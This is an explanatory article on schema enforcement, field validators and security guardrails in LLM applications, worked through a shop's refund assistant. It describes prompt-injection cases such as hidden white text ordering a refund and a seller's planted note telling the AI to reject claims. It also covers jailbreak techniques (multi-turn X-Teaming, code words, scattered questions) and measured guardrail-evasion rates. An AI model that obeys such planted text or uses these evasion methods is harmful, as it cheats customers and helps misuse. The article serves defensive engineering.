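# Do output validators and format checks improve the safety of LLM applications?

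## How LLM applications use model output and what can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text by producing likely next pieces, called tokens. An LLM application is software that sends text to an LLM and then shows the reply to someone, stores it or acts on it. Chatbots are a familiar example. In many other applications, the reply goes directly to a downstream system, such as a browser, a database, a payment service or another model, and takes effect without anyone reading it first.

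Downstream systems need input in a fixed shape, and a model left to itself tends to write prose. Developers therefore often force the reply into a set format and run code that checks its parts before anything else uses them. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) gives the usual reasons: extracting data from documents, filling databases, and letting one AI agent's output serve as another's input. (An agent is a model that takes actions through software.)

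Format checks keep malformed text from breaking the next program. It is less clear whether they also make an application safer, which matters because model output can trigger real transactions. The benchmark study *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) treats model outputs as business interfaces, where a wrong field can cause an invoice to be posted. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) reports that LLM agents increasingly handle customer-service tasks such as refunds, account recovery and travel rebooking.

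### One request, from email to payment

For example, an online kitchenware shop might run a refund assistant. A customer writes that one of the two glass jugs in order 48213 arrived cracked and asks for the money back. The application looks up the order (two jugs at $39 each) and fetches the shop's refund policy. It then assembles the prompt, which is all the text the model will receive. The prompt starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to decide refund requests according to the policy and answer in the required format. The policy, the order record and the customer's email follow.

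All of this reaches the model as one string. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) writes this step as F(p‖d), where the model F receives the developer's prompt p followed by the data d. Nothing forces the model to treat d differently from p. A developer can pass a customer's text to a database engine in a slot that the engine never executes as a command, but a language model has no such slot. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

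For the cracked jug, a good reply looks like this:

```json
{
  "order_id": "48213",
  "decision": "refund",
  "amount": 39.00,
  "message": "We are sorry that one of your jugs arrived cracked. We are refunding $39."
}
```

This is JSON, a common text format for exchanging data between programs. Braces enclose the object, and each field inside has a name, a colon and a value. Quotation marks enclose text values but not numbers.

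The developer describes the permitted shape in a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields, their types and their allowed values. For the refund assistant, the schema could require exactly these four fields, restrict order_id to five digits, and keep amount between 0 and 200. It could also limit decision to "refund", "reject" or "escalate" (which hands the case to an employee). The message field has to accept any text because nobody can list every reply a customer might need. *Structured Outputs*, OpenAI's documentation for its version of the feature, describes support for required fields, text patterns, fixed lists of values, and minimum and maximum numbers.

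An output is schema-valid if it meets the schema, even if its values are wrong. An amount of 78.00 would be as schema-valid as 39.00, and OpenAI warns developers that its structured outputs "can still contain mistakes".

An application can run three kinds of check between the model and the payment service. A format check tests whether the output is readable JSON and matches the schema, though some providers enforce the format earlier, during generation, by blocking any token that would break it. A field check tests one element of the output against something the developer knows, for instance whether order 48213 exists, belongs to the person writing and cost at least $39. A validator is code that runs format or field checks on a finished output, then accepts, repairs, retries or rejects it. The third kind of check, a security guardrail, is usually a trained classifier or a second model that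 tries to detect or block attacks and harmful content in the model's input or output.

If the object passes, the application splits it up. The order number and the amount go to the payment service, which moves $39, and the message goes to the customer's browser or email program. According to guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, when an application passes model text along unchecked, a browser may run a script in the text, a database may execute a query that an attacker has shaped, and a server may run a command. The guidance separates this technical fault from overreliance, where people trust the accuracy of the model's text too much. The refund assistant is open to both problems, because a message can contain a script or a false promise.

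The refund assistant goes from email to payment in a single pass, but agents call the model repeatedly. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), an agent uses the model's output to perform part of a task, then feeds the result back to the model as further context, so text that enters in one round can steer actions in later rounds.

### Four sources of trouble

The simplest failure is a model error with no attacker involved. The refund assistant's model fails to account for only one jug being cracked and puts 78.00 in the amount field, so the shop loses $39. If the model had wrongly rejected the claim instead, the customer would have lost $39.

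*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) collected errors of this kind from models that turned restaurant orders into JSON. One customer asked for two vegan bowls, only one of them with avocado, and the model ordered two with avocado. Another reported a peanut allergy and asked for satay noodles, and the model accepted the order. Both outputs were schema-valid, although the second could have put the customer in hospital.

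Errors in the free-text field can cost money too. In 2024, Air Canada lost a case over wrong information its chatbot had given a customer, after arguing that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions (CX Foundation, 2026). The CX Foundation also reports that Facebook's support agent invented a ticket number for a customer in April 2026.

A jailbreak is input that a user gives a model to make it produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might send the refund address a role-play that includes a request for weapon-making instructions. If this works, the object the model returns may contain a real order number, the decision "reject", an amount of 0, and the instructions in the message field. The payment service still works correctly. The harm falls on anyone the user later hurts with the instructions, and to some degree on the shop that supplied them.

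A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in data the model reads, that diverts it from its task. Suppose the shop also lists goods from outside sellers, who write their own product notes, and the application retrieves those notes along with the order. A seller who has to pay for refunds could plant a line in the notes telling any AI model to reject claims on this jug. The output would then contain "reject", an amount of 0 and a courteous message, and an honest customer would be denied a $39 refund. A different line might lead the model to put the customer's home address into a web link in the message, which would send the address to the attacker when the customer clicked it. NIST observes that such attacks often harm the primary user.

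Researchers have reported both kinds of injection in real products. In 2025, outside researchers told OpenAI about an email that posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and directed ChatGPT to submit an employee's name and address to an outside page. The attack worked in 50% of tests, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that Capsule Security found flaws in Microsoft's and Salesforce's agent platforms that let attackers extract corporate data through public forms, such as contact forms. Both companies issued patches.

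Writers disagree about what counts as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only when someone other than the user supplies the instructions. NIST calls that case indirect prompt injection and adds a direct form, in which the user supplies the overriding instructions. Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) includes among its examples of prompt injection a person who talked a car dealership's chatbot into selling a car for $1. The programmer Simon Willison complained in a March 2024 post that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

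The refund assistant shows why the line between jailbreaks and injections blurs. A customer could add white text on a white background to the email, telling the model to approve $200. The customer is then both the author of the data and the person the assistant serves. David C gives a similar example, in which a job applicant hides an instruction to approve the application inside a CV. The two attacks still differ in their targets, since a jailbreak works against the refusals that the developer trained into the model, while an injection works against the task that the application set. Planted text can turn a refund into a rejection without containing anything a model would refuse to write.

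Finally, a customer may lie. Suppose both jugs arrived whole, but the customer writes that one is cracked. The model reads the email correctly, applies the policy correctly and returns exactly the object printed above. An honest complaint would produce the same object, so no test of the object can detect the lie. Jacob and colleagues leave false inputs out of their definition of prompt injection for a related reason: a lie may do harm, but it doesn't change the task the model is carrying out.

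Someone who lies to a chatbot may harm a third party. In June 2026, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported that hackers said they had taken over well-known Instagram profiles by asking Meta's support chatbot to attach a new email address to accounts that were not theirs. Willison (2026), who had seen several sources confirm the story, thought it hardly counted as prompt injection. He objected to the system's design, which let a chatbot bypass the entire account recovery process.

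OpenAI compares a language model to a human support worker who can give out refunds and gift cards. The employer expects customers to mislead this worker sometimes, so it uses other systems to cap what any one customer can receive.

### What "safety" can mean

People who ask whether a check makes an application safer may be thinking of different kinds of failure. NIST sorts attackers' goals into four classes: breaking a system's availability, violating its integrity (making it work toward the attacker's ends), compromising privacy, and enabling misuse. These classes fit the refund assistant well, but they leave out failures that don't involve an attacker.

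| Meaning of "safe" | A failure in the refund assistant | Class of attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | The reply breaks off halfway through the object and the application stops with an error | Availability, if someone caused it |
| No wrong action | The payment service sends $78 when the shop owed $39 | None needed: a model error is enough |
| No harmful text | The message contains weapon-making instructions | Misuse |
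| No leaked data | The message contains another customer's address | Privacy, if someone caused it |
| No hijacked action | A planted line turns "refund" into "reject" | Integrity |

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* treats deliberate and accidental leaks as separate risks. An injection may trick an agent into sending out raw customer records instead of a summary, and an agent may also share private data by mistake.

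The answer to the title question differs from row to row. A format check helps prevent crashes because it catches the half-finished object before the payment service receives it. It does very little about harmful text, since the schema accepts any string as a message. The cap of 200 on the amount limits the loss from a single payment, whether a model error, a planted instruction or a lie produced the number. But the same schema lets the hijacked "reject" through because "reject" is an allowed value. An operator who tracks only the share of schema-valid outputs could see it reach 100% while the shop keeps paying the wrong people. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* says such a system has become better at admitting candidates, but not necessarily at admitting true ones.

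Two of the meanings can also conflict. NIST describes injections that corrupt the form of a reply without changing its content, for example by having the model replace ordinary letters with look-alike characters, so that later software calls fail. A strict validator in the refund assistant would reject an order number corrupted in this way, so no money would be misdirected, but the customer with the cracked jug would still not have an answer.

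## What schema enforcement and field checks guarantee

Some effects of a check follow from how it works and don't require an experiment to establish. Code that enforces a $200 refund limit will always block a $201 refund. Software that blocks every token outside a schema will never let through the decision "maybe" if the schema doesn't allow it. But these guarantees cover only what the code tests, and the conditions they depend on sometimes fail.

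### How a schema blocks tokens

Before each step, an LLM scores every token in its vocabulary. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of generation methods, describes how these scores become probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Software then draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. This ordinary procedure gives every token a nonzero probability, so a model that has closed its braces correctly 999 times may still omit one the next time.

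Constrained decoding adds a step between computing the token probabilities and sampling a token. A compiler first turns the developer's schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines whether a string is valid. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that follows. The software finds the point in the grammar that the text has reached and computes a mask, which marks each token as permitted or forbidden at that point. It then sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and samples from the rest. The token that ends the output stays forbidden until the object is complete.

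Engines differ in how they track their position in the grammar. According to *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026), the open-source engine Outlines compiles a schema into a finite state machine, which is a fixed set of positions and the permitted moves between them. Nested objects require the engine to remember which braces are still open, so *DConstrain* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) parses schemas with a stack. The parser adds a return point when it enters an inner object and removes it when it leaves.

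Suppose the model in the refund assistant has already written `"decision": "re`. The schema still allows only "refund" and "reject", so the model can generate tokens such as "fund" and "ject", but the probability of "turn" is set to zero.

Let x be the prompt, y the text so far, and A(y) the set of tokens from which the model can still reach a valid output. Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, give a formula for the new probability of a token v, which in this notation reads:

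$$P_A(v \mid x, y) = \frac{P(v \mid x, y)}{\sum_{u \in A(y)} P(u \mid x, y)} \;\text{ if } v \in A(y), \qquad P_A(v \mid x, y) = 0 \;\text{ otherwise}$$

Zeroing the forbidden tokens leaves probabilities that add up to less than 1. Dividing by their sum, the denominator, rescales them.

The rescaling can affect safety by hiding that the model's most likely reply was one the schema forbids. Suppose a customer with two recent orders writes only "my jug is broken, please refund me". The model gives probability 0.90 to asking which order the customer means, 0.06 to "approve" and 0.04 to "deny". (For simplicity, treat each reply as a single token.) If the schema allows only "approve" and "deny", the probability of asking drops to zero. Dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.10, keeps their ratio but raises them to 0.6 and 0.4. If the model then outputs "approve", the payment service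 receives no sign that asking was far more likely before the rescaling.

Masking causes a further distortion in replies of several tokens, because it checks only whether a valid ending exists, not how likely the model is to write it. For example, a schema might allow only "reject" and "refund". The model starts with "reject" with probability 0.8, but 99% of those times it would continue with "until we receive a photo", which the schema forbids. It starts with "refund" with probability 0.2 and stops there 90% of the time. Without masking, it would write a bare "reject" with probability 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 and a bare "refund" with probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so about 4% of its valid replies would be rejections. With masking, it starts with "reject" 80% of the time and must then end the value there, which turns a conditional answer into a flat refusal to pay. Cao and colleagues credit later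 work with correcting this kind of distortion through more elaborate sampling.

Token-by-token masking also depends on the model writing from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in several positions at once, and two tokens that are each valid alone can be invalid together. Cao and colleagues handle this by scoring whole paths through the grammar. On a function-calling benchmark, two diffusion models produced schema-valid output in about 95% and 90% of cases without constraints, and in all cases with them.

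### Asking, checking and retrying

A developer can also put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. How well that works depends on the model and the schema. Geng and colleagues collected almost 10,000 real schemas from public code, configuration files and function-call data. They prompted Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from 2024, with instructions and two examples. It produced a valid object for 90% of the function-call schemas, 65% of schemas with 10 to 30 fields, and 13% of those with 100 to 500 fields.

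Newer and larger models follow instructions far better. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema. GPT-5.4 scored 99.3% for schema-valid replies, on an average weighted toward harder schemas. (Valid replies often held wrong values, and even the best model matched only 83.0% of the expected values on text.) But this measured rate can change with the next model or schema, and it would still leave 7,000 invalid replies in a million.

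Some providers also offer a middle setting, usually called JSON mode, which enforces JSON syntax but not the developer's fields. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested 99 cases and found that enforcing plain JSON worked better than unconstrained generation, and that enforcing the specific schema worked better still. For developers who can't use full schema enforcement, OpenAI recommends a validation library and possibly retries.

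In validate-and-retry, a validator parses and tests the finished reply, and the application calls the model again if the test fails. According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, developers relied on this method and careful prompting before providers built in schema enforcement. The announcement reported a 100% schema match for a new model with enforcement, compared with under 40% for an older model without it. Because the models also differed, enforcement alone accounts for only part of the gap.

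If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of being valid, the chance that at least one of three attempts is valid is 1 − 0.1³, or 99.9%. At 13% per attempt, it is only 34%. Both figures are optimistic because they assume independence, and a model that fails a schema once will often fail it again.

Retrying doesn't avoid the problem with the ambiguous refund request either. A validator that accepts only "approve" and "deny" will reject the model's question each time. If the application retries until an answer passes, that answer is "approve" with probability 0.06 / 0.10, again 0.6. Retrying takes ten calls on average to reach the result that masking reaches in one. Limiting the retries helps, because with three attempts there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that every one is a question, and the application can then pass the case to an employee. A developer can tell from repeated failures that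 the model doesn't have an answer in the required form. Masking hides that signal, and a validator that feeds its error message back to the model may hide it too, because the message pushes the model toward a verdict.

### What the guarantee covers

Constrained decoding guarantees schema-valid output if the engine's grammar matches the schema exactly and generation runs to completion.

Generation can stop before the object is complete. If the model hits its token limit, the output may be correct so far, but no program can use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both list this exception, and both return a status field giving the reason generation stopped. OpenAI also lists cases where its content filter interrupts the output.

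Safety refusals are another exception, and this one is deliberate. When Claude refuses a request, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. Anthropic returns it with HTTP status 200, the usual code for success, so an application that checks only the status will try to read the refusal as a refund decision. OpenAI puts refusals in a separate field. Anthropic also does not guarantee the capitalization of fixed values. A schema that lists "Partial refund" may yield "Partial Refund" without an error, and code that requires an exact match won't recognize the decision.

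Matching the grammar to the schema is harder, because JSON Schema is a large language and every provider supports only part of it. Providers differ, for example, in how they treat two rules from the refund assistant's schema, the five-digit order_id and the cap on the amount. Their documentation from the second half of 2026 describes this treatment as follows.

| Provider | Five-digit pattern | Range of 0 to 200 | What happens to an unsupported rule |
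|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | Supported, except on fine-tuned models | The request fails with an error |
| Anthropic | Supported | Not supported | The request fails with an error, unless a helper library rewrites the schema first |
| Google | Not among the listed features | Supported | The model ignores the rule |

(Fine-tuned models are ones that a developer has trained further on their own examples.)

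Developers notice an error, but with Google's interface, a developer could send the five-digit rule, get no error, and believe the rule is in force. Anthropic's helper libraries carry a milder version of this risk. They move unsupported constraints from the schema into the field descriptions, so the model is asked to respect the $200 cap but can still exceed it. The Python helper does validate the reply after it arrives.

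Engines can also accept a rule and enforce it badly, so Geng and colleagues separate three kinds of coverage. An engine has declared coverage of a schema if it accepts the schema without an error. It has empirical coverage if its outputs in a test are valid. It has true coverage if it permits every valid output and blocks every invalid one. No finite test can establish true coverage, because most schemas allow infinitely many objects. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, and it estimates how reliably an engine enforces the schemas it accepts.

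XGrammar, an open-source engine, accepted 69% of schemas with 100 to 500 fields and had a compliance rate of 41%. OpenAI's service accepted only 9%, but all its outputs for those were valid. Geng and colleagues think the commercial providers were being cautious and had implemented only the features they could support reliably. The test ran each schema once and counted a timeout as a failure, so the open-source rates partly reflect slowness. OpenAI's service also used a different model from the open-source engines.

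A second test used the official JSON Schema test suite, which pairs schemas with valid and invalid examples in 45 categories. XGrammar let at least one invalid example through in 38 categories, while Guidance, another open-source engine, did so in one. However, Guidance had compile errors in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. These results appeared in early 2025, and XGrammar has had a major new version since, so they are weak evidence about today's engines. They are still a reason to run an ordinary validator on the finished output, even when the provider promises enforcement. The validator's code is independent of the engine's, so the two are unlikely to share a bug.

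An engine can also be too strict. If a bug blocked "escalate", the refund assistant could no longer hand a case to an employee, and no validator would detect the bug because every remaining decision would be valid.

Providers' limits are partly mathematical. Cao and colleagues prove that a finite state machine for an object with k required fields in any order needs at least 2^k states, because it needs a separate state for each possible set of fields already written. Twenty fields therefore need more than a million states. OpenAI and Google avoid this exponential growth by having their models write fields in the schema's order, but optional fields bring some of it back. Anthropic estimates that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar, and allows at most 24 per request.

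### Why a schema needs a way to decline

In the ambiguous request, the model's best reply was a question, which the schema did not allow. Adding "ask" to the allowed decisions fixes the example, because all three replies are then valid and keep their probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04.

OpenAI warns that a model will always try to fit the schema and may invent values when the input is unrelated to the schema. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) measured how often this happens by asking questions that the input couldn't answer. For example, an input might give the number of likes (12,400) and replies (870) on a social media post, but not the text of the replies. Usman asked 13 models how people were reacting and changed only the answer format. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in one of 40 trials when it answered in prose. It invented one in all 40 when a sentiment field was required, and in none when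 the field included an "insufficient evidence" option.

The option helped other models much less. Nine open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials when they could have declined, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%. Usman then tested five of the open-weight models under constrained decoding, with the option built into the grammar. In 203 trials, they never used it on the three fields that decided whether an answer counted as invented, but they used it 12 times on a fourth field, where declining had no downside. Developers therefore need to provide a way to decline and test whether their chosen model uses it.

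The type of field also mattered. Given a support ticket with no call transcript, GPT-5.5 in all 20 trials made up a value for a required sentiment field that accepted only options from a fixed list. It never made up a customer quote, because that field was free text and let it write that no quote was available. Fixed lists are attractive for safety because they block unexpected text, but they also block honest expressions of uncertainty.

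Usman's inputs were artificial and came from only two domains. The commercial models received the schema as an instruction rather than an enforced grammar, so they could break the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in all 40 trials with the social media post, explaining in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. That response is honest, but a payment application that requires JSON would treat it as a crash. When the support tickets included a transcript, all four commercial models filled in every field correctly, so their refusals didn't come from a general tendency to refuse.

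The refund assistant's schema requires a five-digit order_id even when the decision is "escalate", so a model that can't tell which order the customer means must still name one. An employee who opens the escalated case could then start from the wrong order. The schema should let order_id and amount be null (JSON's marker for an absent value) and require real values only when the decision is "refund". However, Anthropic allows no more than 16 fields per request with alternative types such as "text or null", because compiling them takes a lot of computation.

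Models also need a way to decline harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found that models complied with such requests more often when the format left no room for refusal, and that retraining restored safety. OpenAI and Anthropic address part of this risk by allowing refusals that don't match the schema. These exceptions don't help when a model has no safety objection but lacks an answer.

### What each field check can prove

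Google advises developers to always validate the final output in their own code. That code can run several kinds of checks, which guarantee quite different things.

| Check | Example in the refund assistant | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | amount is a number | Later code can calculate with it | The number |
| Range | amount is between 0 and 200 | One payment costs the shop at most $200 | Whether the shop owes it |
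| Pattern | order_id is five digits | The field contains no link, script or sentence | Whether the order exists |
| Allowlist | decision is one of the permitted values | The application has a rule for handling it | Whether it is the right decision |
| Cross-field rule | "reject" comes with an amount of 0 | The fields are consistent | All of them together |
| Database lookup | The order belongs to this customer and cost at least the amount | The output agrees with the shop's records | Anything the records don't contain |
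| Model-judged quality | A second model finds the message polite and in line with policy | Nothing for certain | The second model's judgment |

Type, range, pattern and allowlist checks use only the value itself, so they are fast and predictable, and constrained decoding can often enforce them during generation. For the same reason, they can't check whether the value is right for a particular customer or order.

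A cross-field rule catches contradictions, such as a rejection that comes with a payment, but it misses an output whose fields are all wrong yet consistent with each other. Developers can build some of these rules into the schema by giving each decision its own set of fields. Google shows a content moderation schema in which a spam verdict includes a reason and a type of spam, while a non-spam verdict includes a summary. The refund assistant could use one set of fields for refunds, with an order and an amount, and another for questions, with only a message.

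A database lookup deserves more trust than the other checks because it brings in facts that the model didn't supply, provided the application takes those facts from a reliable source. To check who owns order 48213, the refund assistant should take the customer's identity from the login. If it takes the identity from the email or from another field of the model's output, it is comparing one unverified claim with another. Two requests sent a second apart could also both pass a check for earlier refunds, so the payment service should look up the order and record the refund in a single operation.

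A developer can sometimes use a lookup to build an allowlist. Before calling the model, the application fetches the customer's own order numbers and puts them into the schema as the only permitted values of order_id. The model then can't put anyone else's order number in that field. This requires a new schema for almost every customer, and Anthropic notes that the first use of a schema takes longer while the grammar compiles. Anthropic also keeps compiled schemas for up to 24 hours with weaker protection than message content, and tells developers not to put protected health information in them.

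Using a second model to assess output quality differs from the other checks. A range check always gives the same result for the same number, and a developer can read the code that produces it. A second model's assessment may be useful for things no rule can express, such as whether a message promises more than the policy allows, but its reliability has to be measured.

If two situations produce the same output and the same records, every deterministic check must give the same result for both. Better rules therefore cannot remove the limit shown in the lying customer example.

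### Four refund outputs

Suppose the shop runs all these checks on four replies about order 48213, for which the customer paid $78. Its policy allows refunds only for damaged goods.

The first reply breaks off after `"amount": 39.0`. The JSON parser rejects it because the closing brace is missing. Constrained decoding would normally have prevented this, but a token limit can still cut a reply short. The application can then retry with a higher limit.

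The second reply is complete, readable JSON with a refund amount of −39.00. The amount is a number, so it passes the type check, but the range check rejects it. Without the range check, the result would depend on how the payment service handles a negative refund, and a service that applied the minus sign as written would charge the customer. Anthropic's service doesn't enforce ranges during generation, so developers who use it need to check the range in their application's code.

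The third reply orders a $39 refund on order 48231, but two digits of the order number are swapped. The number has five digits and the amount is in range, so the error can't be detected from the object alone. A lookup shows that the order belongs to another customer. The model may have made a mistake, or someone may have been trying to collect on a stranger's purchase. The validator can reject the refund without determining the cause, because the refund is wrong either way.

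The fourth reply comes from a customer whose jugs arrived intact. In the visible part of the email, the customer says they no longer want one of the jugs, which the policy doesn't cover. Hidden white text contains an instruction to record the jug as cracked and refund $39. The model follows it and returns the same object that it returned for the honest complaint about a cracked jug.

| Reply | Format check | Range check | Database lookup | Outcome |
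|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object breaks off | Fails | Not reached | Not reached | Stopped |
| Amount of −39.00 | Passes if the schema sets no minimum | Fails | Not reached | Stopped |
| Another customer's order | Passes | Passes | Fails | Stopped |
| Refund from a planted instruction | Passes | Passes | Passes | $39 paid |

The remaining checks don't help with the fourth reply. The decision is on the allowlist, the positive amount is consistent with a refund, and a second model that reads only the finished object will see a polite message about a cracked jug. The shop's records show who bought the jugs and for how much, but not whether they broke. A photo or an inspected return would add the missing fact, but would inconvenience every honest customer.

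The checks limit what the planted instruction can achieve. If the white text had specified a $200 refund, the lookup would have shown that the order cost $78 and blocked the payment. If it had named a stranger's order, the ownership test would have failed. If the payment service sends refunds only to the card that paid for the order, the attacker can't direct the money anywhere else. The shop can still lose up to $78 on this order.

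## How format checks differ from guardrails against jailbreaks and prompt injection

The hidden white text in the last refund request succeeded because every check tested only the output, which looked normal. The sign of an attack was in the email, which a security guardrail can check before the model answers. The guardrail could stop the request, but it could also miss the white text or block an honest customer who phrased a complaint oddly.

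| | Format check | Field check | Security guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The output, complete or as the model writes it | One field, often along with the developer's records | The prompt, the output, both, or data from inside the model |
| What it tests | Whether the output matches the schema | Whether a value is allowed for this field or customer | Whether the text looks like an attack or harmful content |
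| Predictable? | Yes | Yes, given the records | Only statistically, because rewording can change the result |
| Usual failure | Passes a wrong value in the right shape | Passes errors that the rules and records don't cover | Misses attacks and blocks honest users |
| Whom the developer must trust | The schema's author and the engine's developers | The rule's author and whoever keeps the records | Whoever chose the training examples, the policy and the threshold |

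The main difference is that a format check directly tests the property it guarantees, while a guardrail can only estimate harm or hostile intent, which its code doesn't define. Nobody can therefore list in advance which emails a classifier will block. Randomness is a lesser difference, since many classifiers give the same score each time they process the same text.

### How guardrails work

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", give a formal definition of a guardrail against jailbreaks. Let p be the prompt, r the model's reply and g a harmful goal, such as obtaining instructions for a weapon. A function Judge(r, g) returns true if the reply meets the goal. The guardrail adds a function Assess(x), which returns "allow" or "block", where x can be the prompt, the reply or data from inside the model. On "block", the application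 replaces the reply with a refusal. In simplified notation, a jailbreak succeeds when

$$\text{Assess}(x) = \text{allow} \quad \text{and} \quad \text{Judge}(r, g) = \text{true}$$

An attack can therefore pass the guardrail and still fail because the model refuses, so a weak guardrail in front of a cautious model may appear to work well. The definition also counts only attacks that produce harmful text. If a seller's planted note makes the refund assistant reject an honest claim, Judge returns false for the polite rejection, and the attack doesn't count.

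Input classifiers process the prompt before the model does. Some early ones measured perplexity, which is how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity is high for the gibberish that some automated attacks append to a request, but fluent jailbreaks have normal perplexity. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a perplexity filter let through 62% of the gibberish attacks and all attacks of the other eight kinds. Later classifiers, such as Meta's small Prompt Guard model, are trained on examples of harmful and harmless prompts.

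Injections can be harder to recognize than jailbreaks because their wording may be ordinary. An honest customer could well write "please record the jug as cracked and refund $39". In the attacker's email, only the text color reveals the injection, and the application may strip the color before any classifier receives the text.

Output classifiers process the reply, so they can catch weapon-making instructions however the user got them. But they add more delay than input classifiers, because they need the reply first. Wang and colleagues consistently measured longer delays when the same detection model ran on outputs than on prompts.

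A second-model judge is an LLM that receives the text along with a policy and returns a verdict. In one version of the research system SelfDefend, the judge first summarizes what the user is trying to get. GuardReasoner, another research system, writes out its reasoning before the verdict. Unlike a range check, a judge could follow instructions in the attacker's text while processing it. When Wang and colleagues gave LLM-based guardrails 203 prompt injections, none abandoned its task, but they were only modestly good at detecting the injections.

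Programmable rules range from keyword lists to scripts for a whole conversation. Keyword rules take little compute and are easy for developers to read, but they miss new wording. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, lets developers write rules about what an assistant may discuss. A model matches messages to these rules, so they are only as reliable as that model, and Wang and colleagues classify the toolkit as LLM-based.

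Developers who lack the resources to retrain a model often use lighter filters. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five such defenses on ten small open models. One compared the numerical representation of a prompt's meaning with those of known attacks, and another generated several replies and used agreement among them to choose one. The defenses stopped simple attacks, but long prompts with elaborate reasoning consistently got past them.

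### Thirteen guardrails against nine attacks

Wang and colleagues sorted published guardrails by six properties, including when they run, what technique they use, and whether they examine single tokens, whole messages or whole conversations. The team then tested 13 set-ups against nine kinds of jailbreak, mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. GPT-4o graded each reply from 1 to 5 for harm, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

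The table gives attack success rates for some of the set-ups. X-Teaming, the strongest attack, uses several cooperating models that plan a conversation and revise it as they go. The middle column excludes X-Teaming and is recalculated from the published rates.

| Guardrail | Average over nine attacks | Average without X-Teaming | X-Teaming alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 15.2% | 91% |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 23.5% | 85% |
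| Llama Guard, on outputs | 22.5% | 13.3% | 96% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 7.0% | 91% |
| Gradient Cuff | 14.8% | 8.6% | 64% |
| WildGuard, on prompts | 14.3% | 4.1% | 96% |
| GuardReasoner, on prompts | 13.5% | 3.7% | 92% |

The best guardrails stopped about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, as long as the attacker didn't use X-Teaming. Against X-Teaming, most did nothing measurable. (The attack had 100 goals per test, so a rise from 91% to 96% could easily be chance.)

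SmoothLLM made matters worse overall. It randomly changes characters in several copies of the prompt and compares the replies, which breaks fragile gibberish attacks. It cut their success rate from 13% to 2%, but raised the success rate of ActorAttack, which spreads a request over several turns, from 23% to 89%. A developer who tested it only on gibberish attacks would have concluded that it worked.

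The target model itself stopped some of the attacks in the table. Prompt Guard let through all 315 harmful requests written in Bengali, but only 4.4% of them succeeded, the same rate as with no guardrail.

Guardrails also inconvenience honest users by blocking harmless prompts and adding delay. One version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of a set of harmless prompts chosen because they sound harmful, and Gradient Cuff blocked 8.3% of ordinary instructions. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of the harmful-sounding prompts when it saw only the prompt, but less than 5% when it also saw the reply. Most guardrails added at most half a second of delay, although GuardReasoner was much slower when it ran on prompts.

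Wang and colleagues also ranked the guardrails by averaging five measures of security, speed, memory use and false alarms. Prompt Guard came first because it is small, fast and rarely blocks harmless prompts, even though about 60% of jailbreak attempts got past it. The ranking may suit an application whose worst failure is an embarrassing message, but it is a poor guide for anyone worried about a model helping someone make weapons.

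### Classifiers at AI laboratories

Current commercial models have much more elaborate protection. Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The first version used one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that version added 23.7% to computing costs and made Claude refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

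*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around that design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a harmless-looking program and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". An output classifier that receives only the reply can't tell that "food flavorings" refers to dangerous chemicals.

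Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which evaluates the reply together with the prompt as the model writes it. This cost 50% more than the older design, so they added a cheap first stage called a linear probe. As the model processes a token, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results:

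$$p_t = \sigma(w^\top a_t + b)$$

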